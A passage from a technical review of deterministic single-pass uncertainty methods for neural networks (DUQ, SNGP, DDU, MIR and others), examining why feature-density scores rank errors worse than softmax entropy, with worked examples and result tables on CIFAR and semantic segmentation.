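| PostNet | Entropy regularization | Largest Dirichlet parameter (low means uncertain) | Feature density, which also sets the prediction |

DUQ is a borderline case. Postels and colleagues group it with SNGP in their taxonomy, but their conclusions list only SNGP as using the predictive distribution. The table groups DUQ with SNGP because DUQ's kernel values determine the predicted class.

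Recent reference works still describe the field largely through these methods. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) covers DUQ, DDU and DUE, as well as orthonormal certificates, a method from 2019. Orthonormal certificates are a set of different functions trained to output zero on the training data, so a non-zero output signals an unfamiliar input. The work criticizes the deterministic methods because, unlike the members of an ensemble, they cannot represent several distinct explanations of the same data.

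### From whole images to pixels

Postels and colleagues tested six DUMs on small images but excluded three of them from their segmentation experiments. DUQ did not converge, contrastive training made DCU too computationally demanding, and PostNet was too unstable. Because these three methods failed to scale, the study's claim that DUMs scale applies only to SNGP, DDU and MIR.

SNGP is the easiest of these methods to adapt to segmentation. The segmentation network computes a grid of feature vectors and applies the same small linear layer at every location to obtain the logits. The SNGP version replaces this layer with one Gaussian process whose parameters all locations share.

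For DDU and MIR, the researchers fitted one Gaussian mixture to feature vectors from all locations, which assumes that a given vector is equally likely anywhere in the image. For MIR, they drew 100,000 vectors at random from the training data and compressed each from 1,024 numbers to 32. They computed a score at each location and interpolated the scores up to the size of the image. The paper gives the number of mixture components as 20 in one place and 10 in another, and describes the interpolation in two different ways. The researchers also reduced MIR's decoder to a single layer that maps each feature vector to three colour values. This decoder can probably reconstruct the image from features that retain little more than local colour, which would make it a weak safeguard against collapse.

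Interpolation may put density scores at a disadvantage at the edges of objects. Suppose one location has logits of 5 for road and 0 for pavement, and its neighbour has 0 and 5. The network interpolates the logits too, so halfway between the locations both are 2.5, and the softmax entropy is at its two-class maximum of 0.69. If both locations have a density score of 10, the interpolated score halfway between them is also 10, so it doesn't reflect the doubt about the label there. This could explain part of any gap between softmax entropy and density on segmentation, and computing the density from interpolated features would be one way to check.

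### What the methods cost

In the timings by Postels and colleagues, the deterministic methods differ mainly in training.

| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |

(The paper also lists DUE, but with DDU's figures and DDU's citation, so that row is probably a mistake.)

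DUQ takes more than three times as long to train as a softmax network, because its gradient penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Spectral normalization roughly doubles the training time. MIR adds only 18% to training time but is the slowest of the four at inference, taking about 50% longer than softmax.

The small differences in prediction time depend on the implementation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured DUQ as 25% slower than softmax. Liu and colleagues, with a different network, measured 8.68 milliseconds per image for DUQ, 6.25 for SNGP and 3.91 for an ordinary network. An ensemble of ten took 38.10 milliseconds in the same test, so both single-pass methods were much faster.

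## Theoretical reasons why feature-based scores may miss errors

Density measures how common an input's features are, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong. An input with common features can still have a high chance of error, even in a problem with a single feature and a perfect model, where scale plays no part.

### An example with one feature

Suppose two classes are equally likely, and a feature $x$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around −2 for one class and around 2 for the other. The best possible classifier goes by the sign of $x$. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the density of the feature and the chance that the prediction is wrong are

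$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x-2), \qquad \text{err}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4|x|}}.$$

| $x$ | Density | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.03% |
| 3.62 | 0.054 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 5 | 0.0022 | about 2 in a billion |

At $x = 0$ the classifier does no better than chance, and at $x = 5$ it is almost certainly right. Yet the density is 24 times lower at $x = 5$, so a density score rates that input as more uncertain. A better density model would not help, because this density is exact, and neither would recalibration, because the inputs at 0 and 3.62 have the same density and any function of the density gives them the same score.

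Suppose a user sends the 5.3% of inputs with the lowest density to a human checker. These inputs all lie more than 3.62 from zero and include almost none of the classifier's errors. If the user instead sends the same number of inputs from around zero, the checker sees 68% of the errors.

Density still helps to detect errors here, because few inputs fall in the gap between the classes, where most errors occur. Over all familiar inputs, it ranks errors with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the true chance of error. When the class means move closer together, to −1 and 1, more inputs fall in the gap.

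| Class means | Error rate | AUROC of true chance of error | AUROC of density, whole mixture | AUROC of density, best-fitting class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With class means of −1 and 1, the density of the whole mixture is highest at zero, where errors are most likely, and falls steadily outwards, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse of the right order. The density under the best-fitting class, which Postels and colleagues used for DDU, ranks them no better than chance. How well density ranks errors therefore depends on how far the network separates the classes.

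### Features that do not bear on the class

Postels and colleagues accept that an input's location in feature space is informative about whether the prediction is correct. They argue that features are still a poor guide to correctness because they also contain other information. The example lets us quantify this effect.

Adding features that follow a standard normal distribution in every class changes the density but not the chance of error. The log-density at $x = 2$ exceeds that at $x = 0$ by only 1.3. With 2,047 irrelevant features, for a total of 2,048 as in a standard ResNet-50, these features alone make the log-density vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 32. The AUROC then drops from 0.88 to about 0.51.

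This is an extreme case, because real features are not independent normal variables. But a fitted covariance matrix rescales every direction to the same variance, so irrelevant directions influence the score as much as relevant ones. The remedies for feature collapse may make this worse by preserving more irrelevant directions.

Density also depends on the units used to describe the features, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Replacing $x$ in the original example with its arctangent loses no information, and the classifier makes the same predictions with the same errors. But the transformation divides each density by its slope, which is 1 at $x = 0$ and 1/26 at $x = 5$. The densities become 0.054 and 0.058, so the input at 0 is now rated the more uncertain of the two. A network could learn either version of the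 feature and classify equally well.

### When a shift mixes the classes

So far, an input at $x = 5$ has nearly always belonged to the class on its side, but a distribution shift can change this. For example, fog might move images of both classes to $x = 5$, so that half of the predictions there are wrong. The classifier would be as confident as before, with a softmax entropy of practically zero. In a test set where half the inputs are familiar and half are foggy in this way, density detects errors with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.21 for softmax entropy.

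Entropy is the better score under other shifts. Blur might remove the evidence for either class and move the features towards zero, where entropy is highest. A lighting change might move the features outwards but keep the classes apart, so density would flag many correct predictions.

We therefore cannot predict from theory alone which score will perform best under shift. The example proves that density can fail for reasons unrelated to scale. Whether it failed for those reasons in 2022 depends on where the corrupted images were mapped in feature space and how often the network was wrong there.

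### The missing distribution over weights

An appendix to the 2022 paper offers a different diagnosis, which it presents as an intuition. Methods such as DDU and MIR model the density of the features $z$, given the training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. A limited amount of data leaves many settings of the weights $\theta$ plausible. If $q(\theta)$ approximates the distribution over these settings, the full density is

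$$p(z \mid X, Y) = \int_\theta \left( \int_x p(z \mid x, \theta)\, p(x \mid X, Y)\, dx \right) q(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

A deterministic method has a single setting $\hat\theta$, so $q$ puts all its weight on that point and the outer integral disappears:

$$p(z \mid X, Y) \approx \int_x p(z \mid x, \hat\theta)\, p(x \mid X, Y)\, dx.$$

Postels and colleagues argue that these methods detect unfamiliar data well because they keep the integral over inputs. They also argue that leaving out the integral over weights makes the methods underestimate uncertainty and indicate the network's errors poorly. They suggest restoring uncertainty about the weights.

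Fixed weights can't explain why softmax entropy beats DDU and MIR in 15 of 16 comparisons in the paper's main results (two methods, two measures and four test sets), because softmax entropy also comes from a single setting of the weights. They might explain why both kinds of score usually do worse than ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which use several settings. SNGP provides some evidence for this, since its Laplace approximation amounts to a distribution over the last layer's weights, and it usually ranks errors better than softmax entropy.

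The derivation in the appendix also does not show that underestimation is worse for wrong predictions than for right ones. Underestimation harms the ranking only if this is true, because a score that is too low by the same amount for every input still ranks the inputs correctly.

Restoring the outer integral would also leave the score as a density of features. In the two-class example, the model is exactly right, so there is no uncertainty about weights to average over, and density still ranks $x = 5$ as more uncertain than $x = 0$. With real networks, it is unclear what the average would mean, because a feature in one trained network need not correspond to the feature at the same index in another. Ensembles avoid this problem by comparing class probabilities, which mean the same thing in every member.

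### Distances between images

DUQ, SNGP and DDU are designed to make distances between features reflect distances between images. Postels and colleagues found that strengthening this constraint did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates. They hypothesize that the $L_2$ distance, the Euclidean distance between pixel values, is not meaningful for images.

For example, suppose a greyscale image is 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3.2. Turning a three-by-three patch from black to white moves it a distance of 3, although the patch might decide the class and the brightening would not. If the image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel moves it 32, the largest possible distance, though a person would hardly notice the change.

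This seems a sound objection to distance preservation, but it doesn't separate the methods that rank errors well from those that don't. SNGP uses the same spectral normalization as DDU and does much better. DCU and MIR do not try to preserve distances, and they still mostly do worse than softmax entropy. (MIR is only partly exempt. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, where they introduced it, train the decoder on the mean squared error between pixels, which is the same distance squared and averaged.)

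The choice of distance affects whether unfamiliar images get different features from familiar ones. Even with an ideal distance, the density of those features would not give the probability of error. The objection to $L_2$ distance therefore explains poor OOD detection better than poor error ranking.

### The reply from DDU's developers

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that feature density does not distinguish clear from ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind, so DDU uses softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. They tested this with Dirty-MNIST, which combines ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones, made by blending two digits. The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, but softmax entropy separated them. On pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, the entropy took arbitrary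 values, but density separated these pictures from the digits.

The algorithm in the supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* first compares an input's density with a threshold that about 99% of the training inputs exceed. If the density is below the threshold, the algorithm labels the input unfamiliar and ignores the entropy, because the class probabilities are not reliable for such inputs. Otherwise, it uses the entropy to label the input ambiguous or clear.

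In the example with means of −2 and 2, the threshold is 4.33 from zero. The algorithm would report $x = 5$ as unfamiliar and $x = 0$ as ambiguous. A user who checks both groups catches the guesses near zero, but must also check the 1% of familiar inputs in the outer tails, where the classifier is almost always right. However, the algorithm does not rank unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs together, so one must decide how to rank one group against the other before computing an AUROC for errors.

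The obvious way to get a single order is to add the scores, and there is even some theory behind it. Postels and colleagues started in 2020 from the identity

$$H(\hat y, x) = H(x) + H(\hat y \mid x),$$

in which $\hat y$ is the prediction. For a single input, the two terms become the surprise of seeing it, $-\log p(x)$, and the entropy of its predicted classes. They kept the terms apart, as measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Adding them does not rescue the example. The sum is 2.92 + 0.69 = 3.61 at $x = 0$ and 6.11 + 0.00 = 6.11 at $x = 5$, so the input with the safe prediction still looks more uncertain.

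The supplement criticizes the 2020 paper for estimating both kinds of uncertainty from one density model, a problem it calls objective mismatch. An earlier version of the DDU paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), provides some evidence for this criticism. When the Gaussian mixture was also used to compute class probabilities, accuracy was lower and calibration error was much higher than with an ordinary softmax layer.

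Part of the disagreement is about what epistemic uncertainty is. According to the 2020 paper, it should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model does worse. Mukhoti and colleagues define it as high for an input the model has not seen, and lower once that input is added to the training set. These definitions give different answers at $x = 5$, where the input is rare but the prediction is safe. Density is a suitable measure there under the second definition but not the first, and no experiment can show which definition is right. Epistemic uncertainty is usually understood as the uncertainty that more data about the right model would remove. This seems to favour the first definition, because more data could not improve a perfect model's prediction at $x = 5$.

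When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 1%, 2% and then 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the density of the test images rose and the softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. This is evidence that density responds to data, but some of the rise probably reflects the fitting procedure. One percent of the 120,000 training images is about 120 per digit, too few to determine each digit's covariance matrix for the 512 features of their ResNet-18. With fixed features, the fitted density should stop rising once these matrices are accurate.

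The active learning experiment is more convincing. The network repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next, and labeling ambiguous images wastes effort. Choosing by density worked about as well as using an ensemble of three networks, in a collection with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one.

Density can also reveal an error that entropy misses. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph in which the network mislabels a large patch. Density is low across the whole patch, while entropy is high only along its edges. This resembles the foggy images at $x = 5$, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often it happens.

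The reply is valid but explains only part of the shortfall, since ensembles scored by mutual information have the same limitation and still rank errors well. The reply also treats mixing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a defect, which is true for active learning, but mixing them can help with ranking errors. Mukhoti and colleagues criticize DUQ for giving similar scores to ambiguous inputs and to inputs far from every class, but a network is prone to errors on both.

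### Scores that answer a different question

Li and colleagues criticize OOD detection more broadly. They argue that feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those seen in training, while logit-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which familiar label to assign. Neither is the same as testing whether the input came from a different distribution.

They illustrate the problem for density with familiar data from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data from one around 2, both with variance 1. The model that fits the familiar data best has its mean at 0, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the mean towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then ranks inputs by their value. They find the same conflict in features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where gradually replacing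 the fitted covariance matrices with an identity matrix made the density model worse but improved OOD detection.

Their other experiments show how much irrelevant features matter in practice. They tested Mahalanobis distance, which resembles DDU's density but uses one covariance matrix for all classes, on several ImageNet networks. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

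In a smaller test, a network learned to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This is an example of feature collapse, but the network had ordinary training, so the result does not show that DDU's or MIR's remedies would fail.

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, since unlimited familiar data would remove the uncertainty while unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. But they put a distribution only on the weights of a linear output layer, where familiar data determines the model's behaviour on all inputs. The argument is weaker for ensembles of flexible networks, whose members can agree on all the training data and still disagree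 elsewhere.

None of these experiments tests error ranking, but the critique is relevant to the dispute about DUMs. Uncertainty about the label is close to what one needs to know to find errors, even though it is a poor measure of whether an input is unfamiliar. That would explain why softmax entropy is hard to beat at ranking errors.

The results on scale also count against the idea that feature-based scores get worse as models grow. Detection improved with larger models and more pretraining data, but very slowly. With the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, even a classifier that had seen both kinds of features fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. But if success depends as heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images as Li and colleagues found, good OOD detection on one benchmark only weakly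 supports the claim by Postels and colleagues that DUMs scale.

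## Experiments on small images

If density scores carry too little information about errors at any scale, they should rank errors poorly on small images too. Postels and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each method five times and averaged the results. The test sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, contain the usual test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, each at five severities.

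### Ranking errors on corrupted images

| Method | AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10-C | Difference from softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | +0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | +0.068 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | +0.051 |
| MIR | 0.790 | +0.008 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | |
| DDU | 0.673 | −0.109 |

Given a random pair of one wrong and one right prediction, softmax entropy rates the right one as more uncertain about 22% of the time, and DDU does so about 33% of the time. DDU therefore already does worse than softmax entropy with ten classes and tiny images. This is the best evidence in the paper against the explanation that scaling up causes DDU's deficit.

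The evidence on MIR is less clear. Its AUROC is slightly better than that of softmax entropy, but its rAULC on the same images is worse. Since rAULC gives more weight to confident mistakes, MIR probably makes more of them. On CIFAR-100-C, softmax entropy beats both MIR and DDU on both measures.

Part of each AUROC comes from pooling images of different severities. For example, a network might misclassify 4% of clean images and 12%, 18%, 25%, 33% and 47% of the images at the five severities. If all six levels are equally common, a score based only on severity would have an AUROC of 0.72. DDU's result is below this and MIR's is not far above it. These error rates are illustrative, but their average over the five severities is 27%, the same as Liu and colleagues measured for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C.

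The density methods also ranked errors worse when Postels and colleagues plotted the results for each corruption and severity separately, so pooling does not explain why these methods do badly.

### An earlier set of tests

An earlier version of the paper used different small-image experiments. The researchers rotated the test images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20, and added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolutions) with three hidden layers of 100 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives the rAULC.

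| Method | Rotated MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST | Noisy CIFAR-10 | Noisy SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.541 | 0.071 | 0.434 | 0.842 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.592 | 0.484 | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.606 | 0.847 |
| SNGP | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.646 | 0.845 |
| DUE | 0.590 | 0.245 | 0.596 | 0.816 |
| DUQ | 0.614 | 0.418 | 0.372 | 0.792 |
| MIR | 0.724 | 0.474 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
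| DDU | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.677 |

DDU does worse than softmax entropy on three of the four datasets, although on CIFAR-10 the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. MIR does better than softmax entropy on three of the four, and on MNIST it beats every other method. MIR's score is also a density, so these results count against the strongest form of the estimate explanation. A density can evidently be quite informative about errors when the problem is easy enough.

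(Rotation is an odd test in one respect. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network will be confidently "wrong" about it, and no sensible score would flag the mistake.)

The earlier version concluded that SNGP, DUE and MIR were well calibrated in several of these settings, and that the promising results on toy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. This conclusion is close to the scaling explanation, which the published version rejects. The published version also replaced these tests with the CIFAR corruptions, where MIR no longer has a clear lead over softmax entropy. The published tests alone make the case against density scores on small images look stronger than it is.

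These results also allow a comparison between SNGP and DUE, which the published version leaves out. DUE's score is plain softmax entropy, yet it ranks errors better than an ordinary network's softmax entropy on three of the four datasets. Some of the benefit of these two methods therefore seems to come from how they train the network or compute its class probabilities, rather than from a special uncertainty score.

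### Does stronger regularization help?

If feature collapse spoils the scores, stronger protection against it should improve the ranking. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of each method's regularization on rotated MNIST and measured its rank correlation with rAULC. They warn that for SNGP and DDU, a smaller parameter means stronger regularization.

| Method | Parameter | A larger value means | Rank correlation with rAULC |
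|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | Weight of the reconstruction loss | Stronger regularization | 0.96 |
| SNGP | Bound on the spectral norm | Weaker regularization | 0.61 |
| DDU | Bound on the spectral norm | Weaker regularization | −0.43 |
| DUQ | Weight of the gradient penalty | Stronger regularization | −0.83 |

If the correlations use the parameters as they stand, SNGP ranked errors better with weaker regularization and DDU with stronger regularization, even though both methods regularize in the same way. DUQ got worse as its penalty grew. Only MIR clearly behaved as its design predicts. (The paper's formula for spectral normalization divides by the bound, which would make larger values stronger. This contradicts both the warning and the definition in Liu and colleagues, so it is probably a misprint.)

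The correlation for DDU may be due to chance. The appendix lists eleven values of the bound. If the correlation uses one data point per value, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in five.

A more serious problem is that the test is unsuitable for SNGP and DDU. Spectral normalization protects against feature collapse only in networks with residual connections. The network for MNIST is a multilayer perceptron that compresses 784 pixel values into 100 features, and Postels and colleagues mention no residual connections in it. Without them, a tighter bound makes the features less sensitive to the input, which doesn't prevent collapse and may encourage it. So the weak results for these two methods are not good evidence that preserving distances doesn't help.

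The strong result for MIR may not extend beyond simple images either. The earlier version repeated the test on other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that stronger regularization of MIR could coincide with worse ranking and OOD detection. Postels and colleagues suggest that density models are bad at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, so features that retain more of the image worsen the score.

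### Detecting unfamiliar images

Overall, the paper finds that DUMs detect unfamiliar inputs well but rank errors poorly. Its OOD detection results on small images support this for only some methods. The table gives the AUROC for detection.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against STL-10 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against STL-10 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
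|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.744 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.978 | 0.755 |

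The dataset named first is the training set. STL-10 is a strange choice of unfamiliar data for CIFAR-10 because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so a low AUROC on this pair is not necessarily a fault in the method.

DCU best fits the paper's picture of good detection alongside poor error ranking. Its AUROC is the highest, or within 0.01 of the highest, in five of the six columns, but it mostly ranks errors worse than softmax entropy does. MIR fits the picture fairly well when trained on CIFAR-10. DDU does not fit it at all there, because it ranks errors poorly and also has by far the lowest AUROC against both SVHN and CIFAR-100.

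It is also odd that DDU's AUROC against SVHN rises from 0.663 to 0.809 when the training set changes from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, while it falls for every other method with results for both. CIFAR-100 is harder, with ten times as many classes, so a method that scaled badly should have done worse on it. This suggests that something went wrong with DDU on CIFAR-10 in particular.

### Was DDU implemented properly?

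DDU's developers reported much better results for the same task in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They used a different network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, so some difference is expected. But DDU's shortfall on CIFAR-10 is far larger than that of the other methods in both papers.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Method | AUROC in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* | AUROC in Postels and colleagues | Shortfall |
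|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | DDU | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.316 |
| | SNGP | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.015 |
| | DUQ | 0.937 | 0.843 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | DDU | 0.913 | 0.638 | 0.275 |
| | SNGP | 0.911 | 0.861 | 0.050 |
| | DUQ | 0.859 | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | DDU | 0.875 | 0.809 | 0.066 |
| | SNGP | 0.857 | 0.795 | 0.062 |

The choice of network probably doesn't account for this. The DDU developers also tested a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet-121, and DDU detected unfamiliar images better than the other single-pass methods with all of them. DDU's own results are also a counterexample to the proposal, in the earlier version of the 2022 paper, that density models simply can't distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, so that explanation is unlikely too.

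A third possible cause of the poor results is therefore the re-implementation. Postels and colleagues rewrote every method in TensorFlow. They relied on public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE, but they list none for DDU. Their appendix describes several choices that differ from the original:

- They fitted the Gaussian mixture over 100 epochs with 64 batches. The original computes each class's mean and covariance directly. If the longer procedure did not use the labels, its components need not correspond to classes.
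- They reduced the features to 100 numbers for all methods. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640.
- They scored each image by its best-fitting class, and the original uses the density of the whole mixture. This probably matters little. With ten equally common classes, the two log-densities differ by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and by nearly the same amount for every image that clearly fits one class.

The appendix also lists a ResNet-18 where the main text has a ResNet-50. The earlier version used a ResNet-18, so the appendix may describe the older experiments. It is hard to say which of these differences, if any, caused the poor results. A bug would also explain them, and so would unlucky tuning, since the researchers chose the settings by validation loss, which does not involve the density.

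The developers' own figures also call for caution, because they come from the developers' code and developers have more reason than anyone to tune their method well. But in the same table, the softmax entropy of an ordinary network detects SVHN with an AUROC of 0.944, so a version of DDU that reaches only 0.663 probably doesn't represent the method fairly.

DDU's AUROC of 0.673 for errors on CIFAR-10-C should probably count for little in the case against density scores, because it presumably comes from the same faulty networks or density models. The result on CIFAR-100-C seems more trustworthy, because DDU's shortfall in detection on CIFAR-100 is about the same as SNGP's and so doesn't suggest a problem specific to DDU. Softmax entropy still ranks errors better than DDU on both measures. Similar faults are less likely with MIR, since its inventor was the study's first author. MIR's results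 on corrupted CIFAR images support the estimate explanation only moderately, because it is roughly level with softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C.

Even with a better implementation, DDU might also score below softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that DDU detects the corrupted images better than SNGP and softmax entropy do, but it does not test whether the density identifies the misclassified images among them. In the illustration above, perfect knowledge of the severity gave an AUROC of only 0.72, so better detection could raise DDU's result without bringing it up to softmax entropy's 0.782.

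Users of DDU can avoid the problem by using softmax entropy instead of density, the default in *probly*, to decide which predictions to accept.

The re-implementation may also have hurt SNGP's results. The appendix lists 10 hidden dimensions for the Gaussian process, while the original experiments used 1,024 random features. If "hidden dimensions" means random features, the kernel approximation is very coarse. For two unrelated inputs, whose true kernel value is zero, the typical error would be about 0.32 with 10 features and 0.03 with 1,024. SNGP still ranked errors better than softmax entropy, but with the original setting it might have trailed dropout and ensembles by less on CIFAR-10-C.

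### SNGP's calibration before 2022

Liu and colleagues reported SNGP's expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over ten training runs. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true class. Lower is better for both metrics. Postels and colleagues state that earlier work tested SNGP's calibration only on data without a shift, which is wrong for calibration in the usual sense.

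| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | Negative log-likelihood, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | Negative log-likelihood, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 1.059 | 0.239 | 2.756 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.116 | 1.152 | 0.202 | 2.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.087 | 0.815 | 0.138 | 2.281 |
| DUQ | 0.183 | 1.348 | 0.281 | 2.841 |
| SNGP | 0.090 | 0.935 | 0.117 | 2.626 |

SNGP's probabilities were much better calibrated on corrupted images than an ordinary network's, and about as well calibrated as an ensemble's. The longer SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, repeated the comparison with more baselines. Methods with a Gaussian process output layer again had clearly lower calibration error than the other single-network methods.

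Postels and colleagues added a test of error ranking under corruption, which these figures do not measure. Results can differ between the two kinds of measure. Monte Carlo dropout has a worse log-likelihood in the table than an ordinary network on both datasets, but it had the best error ranking of the methods in the first table. It is still mildly reassuring that two teams with separate training runs both found that SNGP improves on an ordinary network under corruption, one in calibration and the other in ranking.

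### Later tests on CIFAR

More recent work still uses the CIFAR datasets to compare single-pass methods, but not always with corrupted images. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) propose a new method in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* and compare it with DUQ, PostNet, NatPN and other methods on clean test images. They leave out SNGP and DDU. They measure error ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, with correct predictions as the positive class. This measure favours accurate networks because a random order gives an area equal to the accuracy. The table therefore rescales the area so that 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one.

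| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DUQ | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| PostNet | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| NatPN | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The three deterministic methods slightly outperform dropout on CIFAR-10 but do worse than it on CIFAR-100. The larger number of classes may not be the cause, because Ni and colleagues also switched from a VGG-16 network to a ResNet-18. DUQ and PostNet were also much less accurate than dropout on CIFAR-100 (58% and 55%, compared with 66%), so their uncertainty estimates were tested on a different set of errors.

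The test also ranks a different quantity than the 2022 test did. Ni and colleagues used aleatoric uncertainty to find errors and epistemic uncertainty only for OOD detection, as DDU's developers recommend for methods that provide both. This avoids the weakness that Postels and colleagues found in density scores, so the results cannot show whether newer density scores have overcome it.

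## Experiments on semantic segmentation

On small images, MIR's density ranked errors about as well as softmax entropy. If density scores get worse as tasks get larger, MIR should fall behind in semantic segmentation, where a network makes hundreds of thousands of predictions per image. Postels and colleagues tested this with SNGP, DDU and MIR.

### How the study tested segmentation

They used a DRN-A-50 on images of 400 by 640 pixels. This is a residual network, which spectral normalization requires. Its dilated filters sample pixels some distance apart, so they cover a wide area without losing much spatial detail. Training included random crops, flips and small changes in brightness and contrast.

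The first test set, Cityscapes-C, applies the 15 corruptions from the CIFAR experiments to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from German cities. The researchers made the second, CARLA-C, with the driving simulator CARLA. For training and validation, they recorded 32 drives of 500 frames in each of four simulated towns, or 64,000 frames, with the midday sun overhead. The test drives all follow the same route past the same objects, so only the light or the weather differs. The sun sinks in five-degree steps to 15 degrees above the horizon, then in one-degree steps to 5 degrees below it, so 20 of the 36 sun positions are lower than 15 degrees, where the scene changes fastest. Rain increases in four steps, along with cloud, wet ground and reflections.

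In the table, mIoU describes the uncorrupted test images, while AUROC and rAULC pool pixels from all levels of corruption.

| Method | mIoU, Cityscapes | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | rAULC, Cityscapes-C | mIoU, CARLA | AUROC, CARLA-C | rAULC, CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
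| Deep ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

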